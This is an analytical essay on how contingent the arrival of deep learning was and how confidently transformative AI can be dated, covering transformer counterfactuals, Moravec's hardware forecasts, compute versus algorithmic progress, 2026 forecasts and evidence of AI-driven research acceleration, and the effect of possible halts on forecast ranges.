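In June 2017, eight Google researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind nearly all large language models. Earlier language systems mostly used LSTMs, which read text one word at a time. A transformer uses a mechanism called attention to relate all the words in a passage to one another at once, which suits GPUs much better.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small transformers and LSTMs of several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computing. Extrapolating from these results, they estimate that an LSTM would have needed about 77 times as much computing to match a transformer at the scale of 2017. They also estimate that switching to even an early form of the transformer cut the computing needed by a factor of 352 at the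 scale of 2023.

These factors can give a rough delay. The computing used to train notable AI models grew about 4.1-fold a year, so if everyone had kept using LSTMs, the extra computing would have taken

ln(77) ÷ ln(4.1) ≈ 3 years, or ln(352) ÷ ln(4.1) ≈ 4 years.

Much of that growth came from higher spending, which could not have continued indefinitely. If researchers had relied only on hardware getting cheaper, at the 32-fold improvement per decade that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to Moore's law, the delays would have been about 13 and 17 years. The LSTM results also rely on a large extrapolation, and few people have tried to find the best way to train LSTMs at scale. On the other hand, the comparison counts only arithmetic, so it leaves out the difficulty of spreading an LSTM's work across many chips.

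Without Google's "Attention Is All You Need", researchers would probably have found a substitute, and a delay of one to four years is more plausible than one of 13. They had been adding attention to other networks since 2014. A month before the Google paper, a team at Facebook published a translation system that also processed words in parallel instead of one at a time, and combined attention with convolutions. Nobody knows, though, whether the first substitute would have worked as well with more computing power.

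Several groups were also pursuing large-scale training. In 2017 researchers at Baidu found that errors fell predictably as networks and datasets grew. OpenAI released its first GPT model in June 2018, and Google released BERT, another large transformer trained on unlabelled text, that October. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, was new mainly in its size, so its timing depended largely on when someone was willing to pay to train a model that large.

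The delays in the table are judgements based on these rivals and calculations. Each assumes that everything else stays the same.

| Step | Actual date | Who or what else was close | Likely delay without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation in wide use | 1986 | Werbos, Parker, LeCun | 1–2 years |
| GPUs for training | 2005–2010 | special chips, large clusters | 3–10 years |
| ImageNet | 2009 | Chinese characters, smaller photo sets | 2–5 years |
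| AlexNet | 2012 | Cireşan and colleagues, LeCun's group | about 1 year |
| Transformer | 2017 | Facebook's translation system | 1–4 years |
| Large language models | 2018–2020 | Google, Baidu | 1–3 years |

Many of these delays would have overlapped, because a late algorithm adds no delay if the hardware arrives even later. If history were rerun from 1986, an AlexNet-like result could plausibly come anytime between 2007 and 2022. If that range covers 90% of reruns, the standard deviation is about 4.5 years and the relative spread is a little under 0.2.

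### Moravec's forecasts

If falling computing costs set the date, a forecaster could have predicted it without knowing who would invent what. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, tried to do this by comparing the retina, which detects edges and movement, with computer programs that do the same job. He estimated that the retina makes a million such detections ten times a second and that a program needs about 100 instructions for each, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so matching it would take 100 trillion.

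Moravec (2004) recounts in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that in his 1988 book *Mind Children* he estimated that the brain performs 10 trillion operations a second, and expected a $10,000 computer to match that by about 2020 or 2030. Ten years later he had raised that estimate to 100 trillion, but costs had also fallen faster, and he expected a $1,000 machine to reach it by about 2030. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) predicts only that cheap machines will have the necessary hardware in the 2020s.

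Both hardware forecasts were somewhat too cautious. By the early 2010s, a desktop computer with a few gaming graphics cards could do 10 trillion operations a second for well under $10,000. In January 2025 Nvidia launched a gaming card rated at about 105 trillion operations a second for $2,000, or roughly $1,000 in 1998 money. These are peak ratings for simple arithmetic, and the card's price doesn't include the rest of the computer. Still, a forecast made 27 years ahead was wrong by only about five years.

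The link from hardware to intelligence is less clear. By late 2026 AI systems could outperform most people at mathematics and programming, which fits Moravec's date well. But he was estimating the computing power needed to run a mind, and current systems need far more than that to train. GPT-4's training in 2022 took an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which would take one of his machines, running at 100 trillion operations per second, about 6,000 years. So the match between his date and recent progress could be partly coincidence. He also expected robots to match people at physical tasks, where they remain well behind. *Rise of the Robots* gives 2050 as the date when machines with that much computing power would start to rival human intelligence.

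Moravec's changing forecasts also show how much the date depended on spending. In 1974 he thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could produce a suitable machine in about ten years. By the end of the 1970s he expected it to take 20 years with the kind of effort that went into weapons laboratories. He turned to the price of ordinary computers only after giving up on both kinds of effort. In 2004 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Apple computers for about $6 million and passed 10 trillion operations a second, well before that much computing power was cheap.

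Computing costs could have fallen more slowly. Moravec's 1974 chart showed the price of a transistor falling 100-fold per decade. The US military and space programme bought most of the first integrated circuits, which helped manufacturers to cut costs. If costs had fallen 50-fold per decade from 1950, they would have taken until 2023 to reach the level that a 100-fold rate would have reached in 2012. If the arrival of AI depends strongly on computing costs, its date is as contingent as the history of the chip industry.

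### How much came from computing and how much from algorithms

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less computing a newer method needs to reach the same result. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms cut the computing needed by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Computing grew about ten-million-fold in a decade. On a logarithmic scale, computing therefore accounts for roughly 60% of the progress and algorithms for 40%. An earlier study of computer vision found roughly equal shares.

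Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct a gain of only about 3,360-fold over the same period. On the same scale, the switch from LSTMs to the transformer accounts for 72% of it, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text accounts for another 16%. The other changes they tested or took from earlier studies contributed little. Because the two large gains grow with the amount of computing, much of what looks like steady algorithmic progress could come from using more computing with the same few ideas. At a small scale of 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain might be only 20-fold.

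Measurements of this kind remain very uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* finds estimates ranging from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, and criticizes Gundlach and colleagues for extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* warns that three estimates that seem to agree measure different things, since two concern training and the third, from *The Price of Progress* (2025), concerns the cost of running a finished model. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) thinks AI companies probably measure progress every few months, which leaves little time for growing scale to inflate their figures.

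Better data may also account for much of the gain. For *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Dwarkesh Patel and a colleague trained small models using typical methods and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data cut the computing needed by a factor of 12.0, and better models cut it by a factor of 3.7. This comparison begins after the transformer was introduced, so it doesn't contradict Gundlach and colleagues. The benefit of careful filtering may also be smaller for large models.

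The explanations differ in how much the date could have shifted. If progress came mainly from computing, no individual researcher mattered much to the date, but a shock to the chip industry could have delayed everyone. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that almost all the computing power behind AI models comes from a single chip foundry in Taiwan. If progress came from many small improvements in data and methods, those that arrived early would largely offset those that arrived late, and the date would have changed little. If it depended on a few ideas such as the transformer, missing one could have delayed deep learning by several years. If none of the 3,360-fold gain had happened, making up for it would have taken about 6 years at the rate computing actually grew, or 23 years if computing had grown only because hardware got cheaper.

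The pace can also change abruptly. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), reported how well the company's models predict unseen text before any specialized training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated from the results for 13 models that the prediction error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Steady growth in computing would not by itself cause such a sharp acceleration. An extrapolation of computing costs could therefore come close to the right decade for deep learning, as Moravec's did, and still miss a change like this one.

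## How confidently transformative AI can be dated

Recent forecasts of advanced AI range from 2027 to mid-century and beyond, and some forecasters moved their dates by more than a year during 2026.

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) forecasts that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. This milestone is roughly the point at which a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. The update also gives a 35 to 65% chance that AI will outdo top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

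In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but if nobody slows down, he would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028. He reports that Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

Toby Ord expects a longer wait. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, from March 2026, his median is 2038 and his 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years. His forecast is for AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong, and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. In an August interview with Rob Wiblin, he kept the median but could not rule out such AI arriving within nine months.

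The table adds some older forecasts, most of which Ord quotes.

| Forecaster | Issued | What the date marks | Median or expected date | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Nov 2026 | superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | Feb 2027 to mid-2028, by method |
| Lifland and colleagues | Nov 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | around the end of 2027 | 35–65% before 2028 |
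| Patel | Nov 2026 | superintelligence | by 2030 | |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | early 2026 | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 | 2027 to after 2050 |
| Ord | Mar 2026 | AI able to take over, doubling the pace of science | 2038 | 3 to 100 years |
| Ege Erdil | 2025 | full automation of remote work | 2045 | |
| Survey of AI researchers | 2023 | machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 | years to centuries |

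Kokotajlo is also one of Lifland's co-authors, so his two entries show how far one person's forecast moved within a year. Brendan Halstead, another co-author, changed his forecast more. In August, according to the AI Futures Project, he gave only a 60% chance that an automated coder would exist by January 2030. An automated coder is an easier milestone, reached when a company would sooner dismiss its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Three months later, Halstead expected the harder milestone in 2027.

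### Milestones and medians

Mowshowitz lists six things that people date when they talk about AI timelines, including the arrival of a system with particular abilities, its effects on the physical world, the moment when human decisions can no longer change the outcome, and a visible takeover by AI. Even a single forecaster's dates for these can be years apart.

The 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues shows how much the wording of a question matters. The combined answers gave even odds that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but the same odds for every occupation only by 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The 69-year gap probably reflects how people answer such questions more than what they know about AI.

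In 2023, Kokotajlo, Erdil and Ajeya Cotra all forecast when AI would be able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians differed widely even though the milestone was the same, and Kokotajlo's was 2027. Different milestones therefore probably explain a few of the years between Kokotajlo's and Ord's forecasts, but most of the gap comes from different beliefs about what remains to be done and how fast it can be done.

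A vague milestone also makes a forecast hard to check. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in early 2025 that AI comparable to a country of geniuses might arrive by 2026 or 2027 and would almost certainly arrive by 2030. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tries to state the company's prediction precisely enough for events to falsify it, and calls it unlikely to come true.

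A technique can work long before it changes how most people live, so none of the capability milestones is quite a transition. Steam took about 80 years from Watt's patent to have its largest effect on British productivity. AI should spread much faster because software doesn't require building boilers or canals, but a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would still not mean that the economic transition happened that year.

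### History as a starting estimate

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, gives the most formal way to use history in a forecast. He wanted to know what someone should believe about artificial general intelligence (AGI) if they knew how long people had been trying to build it and how similar efforts had gone, but nothing about how good current systems were. Open Philanthropy explains that AGI here means programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human at no greater cost, and dates the start of the field to a 1956 meeting at Dartmouth College.

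The method treats the search for AGI as a series of trials that each succeed or fail, as Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains. In the simplest version, each year is one trial. The forecaster estimates the chance of success in the first year from reference classes, such as ambitious technologies that a scientific field set out to build, inventions that transformed society, and famous mathematical conjectures. Each failed year then lowers the estimated chance of success in the next year a little, because it suggests that the problem is harder than it looked.

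If the first-year chance is 1/k and n years have already failed, then with the usual weight on the starting estimate the chance of success within the next m years is

m ÷ (k + n + m − 1)

If the chance of achieving AGI in the first year of serious attempts was 1 in 300, and the 70 years from 1957 to 2026 passed without success, the chance of AGI within the next ten years is 10 ÷ (300 + 70 + 9), or 2.6%. A first-year chance of 1 in 100 raises it to 5.6%. Someone who thinks serious attempts began only with deep learning in 2012, and picks a first-year chance of 1 in 50, gets about 14%.

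Trials can also be defined by effort instead of time. If budgets grew enough that each of the next ten years counted as five past years, the 2.6% probability would become 12%. In *Report on semi-informative priors* (2021), Davidson considered growth in both researchers and computing. His central estimate was about 8% by 2036, and other plausible inputs gave 1 to 18%. For 2100, he estimated 20%, with a range of 5 to 35%.

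These numbers look very low in late 2026 because they leave out what AI can now do, which forecasters have to add as evidence. Suppose we would be 20 times as likely to see today's AI capabilities if AGI were less than ten years away as we would be otherwise. The 2.6% then becomes 35%, and the 14% becomes 76%. The factor of 20 is invented, but the example shows that strong evidence can outweigh the historical estimate and that the choice of reference class still matters.

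Roodman's median of 2047 for a take-off in world output comes from a curve fitted to economic history and uses no information about AI. It dates an explosion in production, which could follow the invention of transformative AI by years or decades. The estimate is useful mainly against the claim that explosive growth this century would break with everything in economic history, since the curve has output exploding within a few decades. But with a standard error of 16 years, it can't help a forecaster choose between 2028 and 2038.

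### Measured inputs and many competitors

AI forecasters have more to measure than Szilard had in 1933. They can track computing power, spending, test scores and how much AI speeds up programmers. One such trend, the hardware trend Moravec used in his forecast, stayed usable for 27 years.

The AI Futures Project's simplest model shows why measured trends can give a narrow range. It assumes that AI currently makes programmers u times as fast, that u − 1 doubles every d months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a speed-up of U. The wait in months is then

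d × log₂[(U − 1) ÷ (u − 1)]

In August, Kokotajlo estimated a current speed-up of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a target of 20. At that rate, the target would be reached in 21 months, or about May 2028. The date would be September 2027 if the current speed-up were 4, as Anthropic's staff reported in a survey, and early 2029 if it were only 1.3. A threefold difference in the current speed-up therefore shifts the date by only about a year and a half, because exponential growth quickly makes up for a lower starting point.

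The date depends much more on the doubling time. If the doubling time were 10 months instead of 5, Kokotajlo's date would move to early 2030. The date also depends on whether growth stays exponential until AI can do the last tasks that people still do better, which nobody can measure in advance. The AI Futures Project found that forecasts based on how much AI speeds up programmers, company revenue and the length of tasks AI can complete all gave similar dates. This agreement is mildly reassuring, although the same few people chose the inputs for all three.

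Competition is another reason to expect a narrow range. The political scientist Allan Dafoe argued in *On Technological Determinism* (2015) that military and economic rivalry makes a powerful technology hard to hold back. A state or company can decline to adopt it, but rivals that adopt it tend to overtake, conquer or outsell those that don't, so the technology eventually spreads even if most people would prefer it didn't. Rivalry also makes the date depend less on any single team. The AI Futures Project estimates that the best Chinese models are about seven months behind the best American ones, so even if every leading American company failed for separate reasons, the delay could be short.

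Dafoe's mechanism works best over long periods and among rivals who can't make binding agreements. It is weaker evidence about whether something happens in 2028 or 2033. Ord points out in his interview with Wiblin that societies have developed strong norms against some things they could easily do, and he thinks a treaty between the United States and China on superintelligence is possible. Competing companies also share chip suppliers, investors and governments, so competition does little to prevent a shock to all of them from changing the date.

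### Whether research sped up in 2026

If AI is already speeding up its own development, the remaining wait for transformative AI may be short. In that case, estimates of the wait could differ by a large percentage and still be only a few years apart. Many people became convinced that this speedup is happening because of two sets of measurements.

OpenAI keeps a record of how well its models predict unseen text. Cotra and Denain, who work at the evaluation group METR, date a speed-up in the models' improvement to February 2026. The measure of prediction error had been falling by about 0.022 a year, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year.

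The other is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which its staff saw internal data. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), gives the main figures. A combined score from many tests had been rising by about 15 points a year, and from October 2025 it rose by about 29 a year. METR estimated the new pace at 1.9 times the old one, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other ways of judging test difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the extra speed by October 2026. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

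This report was the main reason Lifland and colleagues changed their forecast dates. They calculated that progress at Anthropic was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. They treat the surprise as a reason to expect transformative AI sooner, but it is also a reason to trust their model's ranges less.

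Both accelerations have more ordinary explanations. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up this part of training for two years, so two years of normal research arrived at once in early 2026. After METR's report on Anthropic, the blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, pointed out that OpenAI's models had already doubled their pace in 2024, around when companies began training models to reason at length. Anthropic's pace doubled in late 2025. Each company sped up once, which suggests that Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit later.

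The economist Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, first endorsed METR's findings and then changed his mind. He thinks Anthropic probably gave its researchers much more computing power for experiments, which would explain part of the acceleration. He also distrusts reports that AI makes researchers many times faster. In informal polls at Anthropic, estimates of the speed-up reached a factor of 12. But when OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the latest models instead of an older one, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times.

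Other measures give conflicting evidence of a break. Three of the four measures in Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* show faster progress from about the time reasoning models appeared, but the fourth, based on unusual programming problems with few attempts allowed, fits a straight line. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR noted in December that two broad indices of ability do not show the break seen in OpenAI's prediction error. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

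The date depends heavily on which of these explanations is right. Suppose the remaining work would take six years at the old pace. If the pace has permanently doubled, it will take three. If AI keeps speeding up its own development, it could take less than two. If the recent jump came mostly from clearing a backlog, it could still take five or more. There is fairly good evidence for some lasting acceleration, but much weaker evidence that it will keep compounding.

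Forecasters' recent record favours the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with AI progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts also underestimated it, and only company leaders were slightly too optimistic. But a single surprise in a period this short could make forecasters wrong in the same direction, so the record supports moving a forecast earlier more than it supports narrowing the range of dates.

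### What could make the wait much longer

Ord argues that lasting disagreement among well-informed people is a reason to give a wide range of dates, because a narrow range requires confidence that most of them are wrong. He adds that many forecasters with early median dates also give wide ranges. Early in 2026, Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance that AI would match top experts within about a year and a 10% chance that it would take more than about 25 years.

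Disagreement among experts doesn't by itself show how wide the range of dates should be, because some experts may be ignoring good evidence. Specific ways that transformative AI could be delayed are more informative.

AI may lack a prerequisite that nobody has identified, just as physicists in 1933 did not know about fission. A milder possibility is that the last stages will be slow. Tadepalli notes that METR's evidence is about automating AI research, whereas people who expect a long wait usually doubt the next step, from superhuman AI researchers to AI that excels at everything. That step may require data from medicine, management or manufacturing that accumulates only as fast as people work. Halstead suggests that even the automation of coding could be limited if AI systems' judgement and trustworthiness improve more slowly than their technical skill.

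A single event could delay every company at once. A war, for example, could close the foundry in Taiwan that makes almost all AI chips. On a smaller scale, AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) reports that in November Nvidia stopped sending AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia after the United States tightened its restrictions. This probably won't delay the leading American laboratories, which may get more chips as a result, but it shows how quickly a government can redirect the supply. New laws or lawsuits seeking a halt could stop development directly.

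The companies could also choose to slow down or keep their best models to themselves. Pachocki proposed that each company set limits on its models' capabilities, and not cross one until it can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded by publishing Anthropic's prediction-error record. He supports shared measures for pacing, but warns that prediction error misses whatever models learn in the later stage of training. If the companies kept to such limits, the date of transformative AI would also depend on progress in safety research, but they have not yet shown that they would do so when a competitor moved ahead.

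The AI Futures Project leaves out all such slowdowns. Since August, it has forecast what would happen if AI advanced as fast as is technically feasible, which its members consider more informative than guessing at politics. That is reasonable, but a narrow range from their model does not mean that the actual date can be predicted as narrowly. The atomic bomb's date depended more on governments' commitment than on when physicists discovered fission, so a forecast that assumed full commitment would have left out most of the variation in possible dates.

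### Five steps and a possible halt

An example with invented numbers shows how much a possible halt can matter. Suppose five steps remain before transformative AI, one after another, and each takes a year on average with a constant hazard rate. The same calculation as for any chain of inventions gives an average wait of 5 years, with a standard deviation of 2.2 years.

If there is also a 20% chance that a war, a law or an agreement stops work for ten years at some point before the last step, the average wait rises by 2 years to 7. The variance rises by 0.2 × 0.8 × 10², or 16, from 5 to 21, so the standard deviation becomes √21, or about 4.6 years.

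Counting from December 2026, the 80% range without a halt runs from about the spring of 2029 to the end of 2034. With the possible halt, it runs from mid-2029 to the second half of 2041. The median rises only from 4.7 to 5.4 years, so the median alone barely reflects the risk of a halt, which now largely determines the late end of the range.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumptions | Average wait (years) | Standard deviation (years) |
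|---|---|---|
| Five steps of one year, no halt | 5.0 | 2.2 |
| 20% chance of a ten-year halt | 7.0 | 4.6 |
| 20% chance of a three-year halt | 5.6 | 2.5 |
| 50% chance of a ten-year halt | 10.0 | 5.5 |
| No halt, but a shared 50% uncertainty about the pace of every step | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| No halt, but a 30% chance of an unforeseen sixth step averaging ten years | 8.0 | 7.5 |
| No halt, and each step takes half as long as the one before | 1.9 | 1.2 |

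The length of the halt matters most, because its effect on the variance grows with the square of the length. A three-year halt hardly widens the range, while an unforeseen step with no fixed length widens it more than any of the halts. If AI speeds up its own development, as in the last row, the range shrinks to about a year either way. The relative spread, however, rises from 0.45 to about 0.6, because about three-quarters of the variance then comes from the first step. In the table, a halt is equally likely however fast AI advances, but rapid progress might frighten governments into stopping it, which would make the earliest dates less likely.

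### Old spreads and short waits

Someone could object that the timing of past transitions, which could have varied by centuries, is no guide to a forecast a few years ahead. Farming could have come thousands of years earlier or later because we are counting from a point thousands of years before it began. In 2026 the chips, methods and money for transformative AI already exist, and most of the events that could have changed its date have already happened.

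This is right about the spread in years, which should be far smaller now than in 1956. But the spread may not have shrunk as a share of the remaining wait. For the steam engine, that share had risen to 1 by 1700, and in Roodman's model it stays a little above 0.2. If the average wait for transformative AI is five years, shares from 0.2 to 1 give standard deviations of one to five years. History therefore doesn't rule out an early date or a fairly narrow range, but it counts against claims to know the year.

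These figures cover only how much the date would vary across reruns, but a forecaster also doesn't know the average wait. Suppose someone thinks the average wait is equally likely to be 2 years, roughly as Lifland and colleagues believe, or 12 years, closer to Ord's view, with a relative spread of 0.5 in either case. The overall average is then 7 years with a standard deviation of 6.6, and more than half of the variance comes from not knowing which view is right. New evidence about the pace of research could remove that part within a year or two, but not the part due to events that haven't happened yet.

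Very short-term forecasts can be accurate when the remaining steps are familiar and already funded, as with a railway whose track is nearly finished. The MAUD committee's forecast for the atomic bomb is a closer comparison for transformative AI. The committee knew the physics, but was still wrong by about a year and a half on a date only two and a half years ahead.
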